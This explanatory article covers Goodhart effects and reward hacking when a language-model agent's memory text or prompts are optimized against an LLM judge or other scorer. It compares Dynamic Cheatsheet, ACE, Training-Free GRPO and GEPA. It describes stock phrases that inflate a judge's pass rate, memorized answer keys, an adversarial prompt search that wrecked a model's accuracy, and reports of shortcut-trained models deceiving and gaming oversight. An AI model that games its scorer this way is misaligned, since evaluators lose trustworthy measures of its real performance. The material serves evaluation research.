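# Goodhart effects when an agent's memory text is optimized against a scorer

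## What does it mean to optimize an agent's notes against a score?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to work through a task step by step. The program gives the model a description of the task, and the model writes what to do next, such as a search query, a line of code or a final answer. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The model itself is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers set during training. The weights usually stay the same after release, and many businesses that rent a model over the internet cannot change them.

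A frozen model, one whose weights are fixed, approaches each problem afresh (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, 2025), so it often repeats earlier errors. One remedy is for the program to put written lessons in front of each task description. These lessons are the agent's memory text, and they can be notes on past attempts, a playbook of strategies, or plain instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context adaptation" for the general practice of improving a model by changing its input rather than its weights.

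Changing the memory text can change an agent's behavior without changing the model's weights, because a language model computes the probability of each possible next word from all the words before it, including the memory text. Since that text comes first on every task, one added sentence can affect all of them. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), optimization expanded a one-line prompt, which asked a model to turn a question and a summary into a search query, to about a page. The longer prompt included an explanation that the first search tends to cover only one part of what the question needs, a warning against rephrasing the question, and a worked example. In the example, the summary reports the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

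### A loop that rewrites the notes

A language model can write an agent's memory text, using scores as its guide. Suppose a company uses an agent to review employment contracts. Its lawyers have already reviewed 20 contracts, recording for each one the clause that breaks the law or company policy and a sentence or two on why. (*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar production test suites, which pair each contract clause with a human reviewer's decision, the flagged passage and a written reason.) The agent reads a contract, names the offending clause and explains the problem. A second language model, the LLM judge, compares that explanation with the lawyers' and returns a pass or a fail.

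The agent first attempts some of the contracts with its current notes, and the judge marks each attempt. Then a model, often the same one under different instructions, reads the transcripts, marks and any comments, works out what went wrong, and proposes a new version of the notes. The program tries the new version on a few contracts and keeps it if the score rises. The cycle repeats until the budget of rollouts runs out. Not every method tests the new notes before accepting them, but all of them include attempting, scoring and rewriting.

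The judge in this example could be replaced by any other scorer, meaning anything that turns a rollout into a score. A scorer that checks outputs by a fixed rule, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics, is called a verifier. A user's rating can also be a scorer.

Suppose that after several rounds the agent's notes, which started out blank, contain these lines:

- California law voids most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor after leaving. Flag any such clause in a California contract.
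- In the Harlow Logistics contract, the problem is clause 14.
- Begin every explanation with the words "material non-compliance with governing law".

Every line is in the notes because the score rose after the rewriting model added it, and the loop has no step that distinguishes between the different reasons for a rise. The legal rule helps the agent find bad clauses. The line about Harlow Logistics records the answer to one of the 20 contracts. The stock phrase makes the judge more likely to pass an explanation, because the lawyers tended to use it when they had found something serious, so explanations containing it usually deserved to pass.

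### Training the weights on the same scores

The older way to use such scores is to change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), a scorer marks the model's attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, judges each attempt against others at the same question, using 64 attempts per question in that work. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. When all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to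 the update. GRPO also penalizes divergence from a reference copy of the model, which limits how far optimizing for reward can change it.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps the comparison within a group but freezes the weights. A model reads summaries of the better and worse answers, describes how they differed, and adds the lesson to a library that the agent reads next time. Dynamic Cheatsheet, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) and GEPA are other versions of this loop, which closely resembles weight training. Agrawal and colleagues use a single formula in which prompts and weights are both learnable parameters of a system with one score to maximize, and GEPA holds the weights constant.

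### Proxy score and true performance

Some notation helps to say what can go wrong. Let x be a task (here, a contract), y an output of the agent (a review) and p the memory text. Given p and x, the frozen model produces each possible y with some probability, written π_p(y | x), which is the agent's policy under p. Every output has two values. R(x, y) is how good the review really is, and R̂(x, y) is the mark the scorer gives it. Now average over the tasks the agent will meet and the outputs it may produce on each:

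J(p) = E[R(x, y)], the true performance

Ĵ(p) = E[R̂(x, y)], the proxy score

Here E is the average, with x drawn from the agent's tasks and y from π_p. The notation follows *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which also cautions that R is an idealization. In practice, people estimate R with expert reviews or independently written tests, which are sometimes wrong too.

The loop raises the proxy score as a way to improve true performance, but under Goodhart's law true performance may not improve with it. The law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," through Keith Hoskin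 to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. Searching for the largest M finds options where G is large, but also options where ξ is large, and M alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The severity of the problem depends on how often extreme discrepancies occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, in which the measure stops correlating with the goal but the goal keeps rising. In a Goodhart effect, therefore, the measure and the goal diverge, but true performance need not fall.

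The stock phrase in the contract notes only increases ξ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mechanism with length instead of vocabulary. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Likewise, the phrase was correlated with good legal work but did not cause it.

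### Two tests for three notes

The discrepancy in the contract example has two sources, and they need separating. The loop never observes Ĵ(p), which is an average over all the contracts the agent might meet. It observes only the average mark on its own 20. Call that Ĵ₂₀(p). The distance between the reported score and the truth then splits in two:

Ĵ₂₀(p) − J(p) = [Ĵ₂₀(p) − Ĵ(p)] + [Ĵ(p) − J(p)]

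The first bracket measures how unrepresentative the 20 contracts have become. When optimization makes it grow, the notes are overfitting to cases, which means they produce gains on the tuning examples that do not appear on new examples, even with the same scorer. The second bracket is the scorer's error. Reward hacking occurs when this error grows because the notes exploit the scorer's mistakes. The growth matters more than the size, since a judge who was equally generous to every review would produce a gap before any optimization began.

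Two checks correspond to the two brackets. One is to run the agent on a held-out set, meaning contracts that neither the rewriting model nor the rule for choosing among versions has used. The other is to bring in a new judge. Suppose the agent passed 10 of 20 contracts with no notes, and that the new judge happens to agree with the lawyers every time. The invented tally might look like this:

| Contracts passed | Tuning contracts, old judge | New contracts, old judge | Tuning contracts, new judge | New contracts, new judge |
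|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no notes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Added by the legal rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Added by the Harlow line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Added by the stock phrase | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 17 | 14 | 13 |

The company's dashboard shows a rise from 50% to 90%. If the new contracts are typical, true performance rose only from 50% to 65%. Of the 25-point gap between the reported 90% and the true 65%, 5 points come from overfitting and 20 from reward hacking.

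The held-out contracts expose the Harlow line but not the stock phrase, because the old judge is as susceptible to the phrase on a new contract as on an old one. The new judge can reveal the phrase but will miss the Harlow line, since clause 14 really is the problem in the Harlow contract and any competent judge will pass that review. Wahi argues that independent inputs and independent evaluators address different problems, and that careful researchers report which they used. Both checks can fail. A second judge may have the same weakness for familiar phrasing, and with 20 contracts worth five points each, chance alone could easily produce a drop from 18 to 17.

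Some papers draw this line elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, which fits the formula above, where both brackets are Goodhart effects. The meaning of "reward hacking" is less settled. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it formally as a shift toward outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true objective. The stock phrase would not qualify under this definition, because it doesn't make the reviews worse. Wahi also counts exploits that raise the proxy without changing quality. That broader sense is more useful for memory text, where an exploit may inflate the score without doing any other harm.

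Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used both checks in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, which applied GEPA to an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. They used 24 tasks to generate changes and another 24 to choose among the resulting prompts. The winning prompt contained sound general rules, such as one citation per claim, but nearly half its words were an answer key to training questions. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used for choosing, but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 with a judge from another company's model family, compared with 0.069 with the original judges. The gain on held-out tasks therefore does not appear to be an artifact of one family of judges, though 12 tasks is a small sample.

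The answer key doesn't explain the missing gain, because the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the training questions the key was written from, hardly more than on unfamiliar topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a winner on a small set of tasks with a noisy judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart. Score and goal correlate imperfectly, so the top-scoring version is usually a little lucky as well as good. Overfitting to cases can thus occur even when no memorized answer raises the score, and finding memorized answers in a prompt doesn't establish that they inflated its score.

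Any agent improved in this way raises the questions of whether its memory text overfits the cases that shaped it and whether optimizing text carries the risks of training weights. On overfitting, *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* lists avoiding it among the advantages of leaving the weights alone, but the run by Lumer and colleagues overstated its own gain by a factor of about 2.6 on the tasks used for selection. On the second question, stock-phrase exploits do occur outside invented examples. In one of Wahi's production loops, vocabulary that the judge favored raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving defect detection. Weight training also raises a concern beyond inflated scores, since Wang and colleagues review evidence that models trained into seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive and to game oversight in other settings. It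 is harder to say whether anything similar follows when the shortcut is in a page of notes and the weights never change.

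## How do the four methods turn experience and scores into text?

In the contract example, the program tested each new version of the notes and kept it if the score rose. A program can also show scores to the model that writes the notes, or use them to decide which attempts to learn from. Dynamic Cheatsheet uses scores in none of these ways, GEPA tests every new prompt before keeping it, and the other two methods fall in between.

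### Dynamic Cheatsheet

Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single document, the cheatsheet, and revises it as the agent works through a series of questions. One language model does two jobs under different instructions. As the solver, it reads the cheatsheet and the next question and writes an answer. As the curator, it reads the cheatsheet, the question and that answer, and writes a new cheatsheet. Suzgun and colleagues write the two steps like this, where xᵢ is the current question, Mᵢ is the cheatsheet and ỹᵢ is the answer:

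ỹᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, ỹᵢ)

Neither step uses a score. The curator is meant to keep whatever will help with later questions, fix or delete entries that turned out wrong, and keep the document compact. It never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solver got the question right. Suzgun and colleagues marked the answers only to report how well the method worked.

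These equations describe the cumulative variant, DC-Cu. It revises the cheatsheet after answering, too late to help with the current question, and it loses old questions unless the curator copied them into the cheatsheet. In the retrieval variant, DC-RS, the program first looks up the three earlier questions most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers to them. The curator uses these to revise the cheatsheet, and then the solver answers. The retrieved answers aren't marked right or wrong either, so a wrong one can be reused as an example to follow.

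The largest gain came on the Game of 24. Each puzzle gives four numbers, and the player must use each exactly once in an expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, solved 10 of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt and 99 with DC-RS. Early in the series it wrote a short Python program that tries the possible combinations, and the curator stored the program in the cheatsheet. The solver then ran roughly the same code on every later puzzle. A computer can check every combination almost instantly because there are only 7,680 ways to order four numbers, choose three operations and place the brackets.

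The program really does solve the puzzles, although a jump from 10% to 99% looks suspicious. The scorer accepted any expression that followed the rules and came to 24, which is the definition of a solution. The solver's instructions also encouraged it to write Python. The program passes both checks from the contract example, since it works on new puzzles and a new judge who knew the rules would accept its answers.

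Python does the arithmetic and the search here, so the rise of 89 points is very little evidence of how well GPT-4o does either without tools. The result would mislead someone who wanted the puzzle to measure those abilities. Whether a high score is a Goodhart effect depends on what the score was meant to measure.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran a control in which the solver got the same detailed instructions but an empty cheatsheet. GPT-4o then solved 19% of the puzzles, so the stored program accounts for most of the gain. The gain was smaller on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition that many of these papers use as a test. Under DC-Cu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, went from 7 correct answers to 15 on the 30 questions of the 2024 exam, but it got 11 with the empty cheatsheet. About half the improvement therefore came from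 better instructions rather than from anything the agent had learned.

The cheatsheet did not always help much. On a set of engineering questions, GPT-4o fell from 53.2% to 44.0% under DC-Cu. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 12% to 14% on the Game of 24, because it kept doing the arithmetic itself and never stored a program. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty rule in the cheatsheet can spread to similar questions, just as a good one can. The curator's own judgment is the only defense against this.

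### Agentic Context Engineering

The curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet has to write out the whole document again at every step, and language models are better at reading long texts than at reproducing them. Suzgun and colleagues saw the curator write a remark that the earlier content was preserved instead of copying that content, so the next cheatsheet contained the remark but not the notes.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and payments. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

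Context collapse isn't a Goodhart effect, since the loop wasn't optimizing any measure when it discarded the notes. It is closer to the opposite problem, because Dynamic Cheatsheet has no step that tests a new version of the notes. A program that tested the 122-token version on a reasonable number of tasks would probably have rejected it.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) deals with collapse by never asking a model to rewrite the whole document. Its memory text is a playbook made of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters that record how often the bullet helped and how often it did harm. Three roles, all filled by the same model in the main experiments, keep the playbook up to date:

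- The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in front of it and can point out which bullets it used.
- The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback on it, works out what went wrong, and tags each of those bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral.
- The Curator reads the Reflector's diagnosis and the current playbook, and proposes only the bullets that are missing.

Ordinary code then merges the new bullets into the playbook without using a language model. Zhang and colleagues call each small batch of changes a delta update. To remove repetition, the code converts each bullet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merges bullets whose lists are close enough. It can also prune a playbook that exceeds a set length.

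The prompts for AppWorld include a worked example of one update. The task is to add up the money sent to roommates since January 1. The agent's code looks for roommates by searching payment descriptions for words like "rent" and "utilities", and it fails a test because it returns 79 instead of 1,068. The Reflector receives the failed test and a correct program, which looks up the roommates in the phone's contacts, and attributes the error to the agent's use of an unreliable source. The Curator then issues a single "add" operation, with a bullet telling the agent to identify people through the phone's contacts and never to guess from payment descriptions.

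The score influences this playbook through feedback that the Reflector reads. In the version with answer labels, the Reflector sees a full report of which tests failed and a program known to be correct, which is much more informative than a number. The Curator is told that the answers will be missing when the agent later uses the playbook, and is asked for content that will lead to predictions that "likely align with ground truth". In the version without labels, the Reflector relies on signals such as whether the code ran or crashed. Neither version checks that a new bullet raises the score before adding it. The counters allow some correction afterwards, but they record the Reflector's opinion of each bullet rather than its measured effect.

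To test how much harm bad bullets could do, Zhang and colleagues replaced the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to give harmful advice. On a task of labeling figures in financial documents, the base model scored 70.7% and normal ACE scored 78.3%. With harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the base model's, to 66.7%, only when every step was harmful. So good bullets dilute a modest number of bad ones. This is reassuring about random errors, but it doesn't show what happens when a bad bullet raises the score.

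On AppWorld, ACE raised the average across four completion measures from 42.4% to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, when the Reflector could see the answers. GEPA reached 46.4% in the same comparison. In a further experiment, ACE rewrote the entire playbook each time, and the average of two of these measures rose only from 53.3% to 56.9%, compared with 70.3% for delta updates. Most of the benefit on this benchmark seems to come from keeping what the agent has already learned.

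One headline comparison between ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet is uneven because ACE started with a playbook built from separate training tasks, while Dynamic Cheatsheet started with nothing. When the agent learned from the test tasks as it went along, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%. ACE scored 56.1% when it also started with nothing.

ACE's playbooks are long by design. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can pick out what it needs from a detailed text, and that short prompts leave out the small facts that agents depend on. They accept that some tasks need much less text. A puzzle like the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule.

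### Training-Free GRPO

ACE draws its lessons from one attempt at a time. Training-Free GRPO, like ordinary GRPO, has the agent attempt each question several times (five in the mathematics experiments) and learns from the differences. A scorer marks each attempt, and the model writes a step-by-step summary of it. The prompt for the summary includes the mark and the correct answer so that the model can explain where an attempt went wrong.

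As in ordinary GRPO, a group whose attempts all earn the same reward provides no learning signal, so the program skips it. When some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, the model compares the summaries, explains why some succeeded, and suggests changes to a library of lessons. The paper calls this explanation a "semantic advantage" because it replaces GRPO's numerical advantage.

Using a second prompt, the model combines the suggestions from the whole batch of questions into a final set of changes. The program can add, delete, or modify a lesson, or keep the library as it is. Every later attempt starts with the new library in the prompt. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* compares the stabilizing effect of the frozen weights to GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model.

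One of the learned lessons is to check that a solution to a geometry problem lies within the segment in question and not on its extension. A lesson like this would come from a group in which the agent made that check in its successful attempts but not in its failed ones. In the paper's example, a problem about two rectangles, the agent needs the length of part of a 107-unit side. Its algebra gives 104 and 294, and it uses the lesson to reject 294. Without the library, the agent had placed one of the rectangles on the wrong side of a line and answered about 106.9.

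The main experiment used 100 problems from a public collection of mathematics questions. The agent went through them three times, making about 1,500 attempts, and the library changed once per pass, so there were only three learning steps. The process took six hours, cost about $18, and produced 48 lessons.

To test the library, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an updated DeepSeek-V3.1, 32 times on every AIME question and averaged the results. With a Python tool available, the library raised the model's score from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 exam, about one more question out of 30, and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 exam, about one and a half more. Lessons that the model wrote without practice did not help (79.8% and 67.3%). With one attempt per question instead of five, the scores were 80.4% and 69.3%, so comparing attempts seems to matter.

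The paper also reports that its $18 library beats models whose weights cost $10,000 or more to train. Its final scores are higher, but the library was used with a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which scored 80.0% on the 2024 exam without any lessons. The 32-billion-parameter models in the comparison started at around 30%. Training one of them with a method called ReTool raised its score from 29.6% to 67.0%. Applying Training-Free GRPO to a different model of the same size raised its score from 29.1% to 33.5%. At that size, changing the weights raised the score about eight times as much as changing the text.

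In this method, rewards determine which groups produce a lesson and indicate to the model which attempts to treat as good examples. The program doesn't use them after that, because it adopts the new library without comparing it with the old one. The method also loses the size of the advantage. GRPO makes a larger adjustment when an output did much better than its group, but a sentence of advice has no built-in strength to reflect that margin.

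The instructions are meant to keep the library general. They specify strategic patterns rather than specific calculations, and they limit each lesson to 32 words. The model doesn't always follow them, and one published lesson, about using invariants to prove that something is impossible, has more than 50 words.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is a prompt optimizer. It searches for a good set of instructions during a tuning phase, and the agent then uses the winning set unchanged, without adding lessons during use. Many agents have several modules, such as one that writes search queries and another that composes the answer, each with its own prompt. GEPA rewrites one module's prompt at a time. These prompts count as memory text because the agent reads them before every task.

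The program begins by splitting the available tasks into a feedback set, which the rewriting model can learn from, and a validation set, which it uses only for scoring. It also starts a pool of candidates that contains just the original prompts. Then it repeats these steps until the budget of rollouts runs out:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool to serve as the parent.
2. Run the parent on a small random batch of feedback tasks, a minibatch, and collect the scores along with any written feedback, such as compiler errors or the parts of a rubric that the answer failed.
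3. Show all this to a language model, which works out what the prompt got wrong and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same minibatch. Discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, add the new version to the pool and run it on the whole validation set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA chooses the parent in step 1. GEPA looks at each validation task separately and notes which candidates got the best score on it. Always picking the candidate with the best average tends to get the search stuck, because the program uses its budget on small variations of one idea. Suppose there are four validation contracts, and prompt A passes the first three, prompt B passes the third and fourth, and prompt C passes the first two. The program drops C, since A does at least as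 well on every contract and better on one. It keeps B despite its lower average, because only B passes the fourth contract. A has the best score on three contracts and B on two, so the program picks A as the parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the Pareto rule with always picking the candidate with the best average score. Across four tasks, Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, improved by 12.4 points with the Pareto rule and by 6.1 points with the simpler rule.

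GEPA can also merge two candidates, for example by combining a good query-writing prompt from one line of descent with a good answering prompt from another. Merging raised the average score for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 65.2% to 66.4%, but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.9% to 52.4%. Agrawal and colleagues think that GEPA may have merged at the wrong times for Qwen3 8B.

In Zhang and colleagues' run of GEPA on AppWorld, the resulting prompt, like the worked example in ACE, tells the agent to find roommates through the phone's contacts. It also tells the agent to describe payment requests with the words "I paid for cable bill", and to put files created in March in a folder for Rome and files created in April in one for Santorini. The advice about contacts is useful in general. The other two instructions look like leftovers from particular training tasks, and testing prompts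 against a score did not remove them.

The test in step 4 uses the same tasks that the rewriting model has just read about, so a memorized answer can pass it. In the contract example, the line about Harlow Logistics would pass if the Harlow contract were in the minibatch. That line would not raise the score on the validation set, but the stock phrase would, so GEPA would probably keep the phrase.

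On AppWorld, GEPA used 1,026 of its 1,455 rollouts on validation, equivalent to 18 complete passes through a set of 57 tasks. The rewriting model never receives the validation scores, but GEPA uses them to choose which prompts to develop further and which one to select at the end.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. Because both methods start from the same model, this is a fairer comparison of optimizing text with training weights than the one in the Training-Free GRPO paper. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

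| Task | Before tuning (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
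| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and by about six points on average. The exception was AIME, where GRPO gained nearly 11 points and GEPA fewer than five. This may be because instructions help most when the model lacks information about the task, such as what a second search is for, and help less when the problem is simply hard. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 rollouts and lost a point on IFBench, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap. Most of these GRPO runs trained only a small set of added weights to save money, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the weights.

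Another experiment illustrates how much a prompt can change a frozen model's behavior. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that made the model do worse. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly and contain everything needed to solve it. GEPA found one that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On AIME 2025, it cut the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini, a small 2025 OpenAI model, from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A person would probably not write such a prompt on purpose, but the search found it because the program kept whatever moved the score in the chosen direction.

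### How directly each method optimizes a score

GEPA optimizes a score most directly, because it keeps only prompts that score well. Training-Free GRPO comes next, since it uses rewards to choose lessons but doesn't test the library afterwards. ACE ranks slightly lower because it looks for a lesson in every attempt, whatever the score. The order of Training-Free GRPO and ACE is debatable. Ranking the methods by how much of the answer key the writing model sees might put ACE first, but Dynamic Cheatsheet would still be last.

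The ranking affects how an exploit could get into the text. With GEPA, the stock phrase from the contract example could appear by accident and survive because the marks went up, even if the model wrote it for no particular reason. With Training-Free GRPO, the model would have to identify the phrase as something the passing reviews contained and the failing ones did not, which is quite possible because the method puts the two side by side. ACE's Reflector might take the phrase from the lawyers' reference explanations. Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator would have no marks to show that the phrase had any value.

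More recent work combines long playbooks with the kind of test GEPA uses. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* that GEPA favors prompts that are too brief, while ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet accumulate too much. In their system, one agent writes instructions for learning from experience, and another follows them to produce the context, which can include files and code as well as notes. A new context replaces the current one only if it does better on a validation set. The contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the average relative improvement over earlier methods was 16.9%.

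This design optimizes the score even more directly than GEPA does, because the agent that writes the learning instructions can see the training and validation scores of every earlier version. Ye and colleagues report that the agent uses these scores to detect and correct overfitting. But the validation scores now influence what the agent writes as well as which version the program keeps, so only a separate test set can give an unbiased estimate of the final version's performance.

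The table lists the four main methods from the most direct to the least.

| Method | What the method edits | What the writing model sees | Must a new version beat a score? | What limits length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt of one module at a time | Attempts, scores and written feedback from the scorer | Yes, on a minibatch to enter the pool and on the validation set to win | No fixed limit; a longer prompt survives if it scores better |
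| Training-Free GRPO | A library of short lessons | Summaries of several attempts at one question, with marks and the correct answer | No | An instruction to stay within 32 words per lesson, and merging of similar lessons |
| ACE | Separate bullets in a playbook | One attempt, the results of running it and, where available, test reports and correct answers | No | Removal of near-duplicates, and pruning above a set length |
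| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The whole cheatsheet | The latest answer or similar past answers, without marks | No | The curator's instruction to keep the document compact |

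## Does a frozen model limit how far a scorer can be exploited?

All four methods do not change the model's weights. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes the frozen model as a source of "built-in stability analogous to the KL-divergence constraint in GRPO", a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If that is right, the frozen model limits how far any notes can exploit a scorer, even if nobody checks them.

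### What a KL penalty does

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. For each output the model produces now, work out how many times likelier that output is than it was before, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs the model now produces:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) × log[new(y) / old(y)]

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the model now often writes things it used to write rarely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

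Suppose the contract agent used the phrase "material non-compliance with governing law" in 1% of its reviews, and a new line in its notes raises this to 90% without changing anything else. A review with the phrase is now 90 times as likely as before, and log 90 is about 4.5. A review without it is about a tenth as likely, and log 0.1 is about −2.3. The average over the new reviews is 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 3.8 nats.

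GRPO multiplies this divergence by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the quantity that training maximizes. A shortcut that adds a little reward but changes the model's behavior a great deal therefore lowers that quantity.

At the weights normally used, the KL penalty only weakly limits over-optimization. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters until its score on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued training with different values of β, the penalty's weight. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the score still eventually fell. At 1, it neither fell nor improved. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used 0.001, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty. The experiment rewarded correct answers, so the decline was due to overfitting to the training cases rather than reward hacking.

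Older evidence about flawed scorers supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward the model reached for a given amount of change, although this result may depend on the training settings. So even if freezing the model worked exactly like a KL penalty, that would give little assurance against exploitation of the scorer.

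### How far a few words can move a frozen model

The analogy is also far from perfect, because new notes change a frozen model's output probabilities and Training-Free GRPO has no penalty on the size of that change.

Adding text can even be equivalent to changing the weights. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified version of a language model's layers, putting text in front of an input has exactly the same effect as leaving the text out and making a particular, simply structured change to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind of layer that current models use. The equivalent change differs from one input to the next, so adding notes is not quite the same as retraining the model. Still, unchanged weights are only weak evidence that the model's behavior hasn't changed.

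Experiments confirm that a small amount of text can have a large effect on a model's output. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic search to find short strings that make a model produce a chosen next token. Strings of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely. The models are now old, and the search controlled only one token of output, so this is evidence of what is possible rather than of what ordinary notes do.

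*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) comes closer to the case of an agent's playbook. The researchers wanted to plant bad rules that would each lower a small model's accuracy on one type of question by at least 30 points. A rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten cut arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 10% for Qwen3-4B and from 57% to 13% for Phi-4-mini. Changing only the playbook's spacing moved overall test scores by about four points at most, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain drops this large.

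The same experiment provides the best evidence that a frozen model limits exploitation. It tested ten rules, and the other nine did not do enough damage. Neither model followed rules that contradicted plain facts, such as one that treated a week as six days, so what a model learned in training can override its notes. But the rule that worked reads like a preference about how to present an answer, and so do many exploits. The instruction to use the stock phrase contradicts nothing the model learned in training, so a frozen model would probably follow it.

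### Selection has a limit that text lacks

Another way to use a scorer without touching the weights does come with a real bound on KL divergence. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question and the program returns the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence from the original model is at most

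log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 0.64 nats with 4 answers and 3.6 nats with 100. It exists because every answer comes from the original model, so the program can only choose from what that model was already likely enough to write.

Rare exploits therefore take many candidates to find. If 1 review in 100 contains the stock phrase, and a review with the phrase always wins, the program needs about 230 candidates per contract for 90% of the winners to contain it. With the 11-word line in the notes, the program gets the same result from one attempt per contract.

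GEPA also keeps the highest-scoring candidates, but these are prompts, and each can make the agent behave differently. The best-of-n bound therefore doesn't apply to the agent's outputs. It also doesn't cover the total change when a program first rewrites the notes and then selects among several answers. As Wahi points out, the bound then measures distance from the model with its new notes, which may already be far from the model with its original notes.

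A bound on distance is not a guarantee of good results either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As selection against a small model became stronger, the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n was close to

true reward = d(α − βd)

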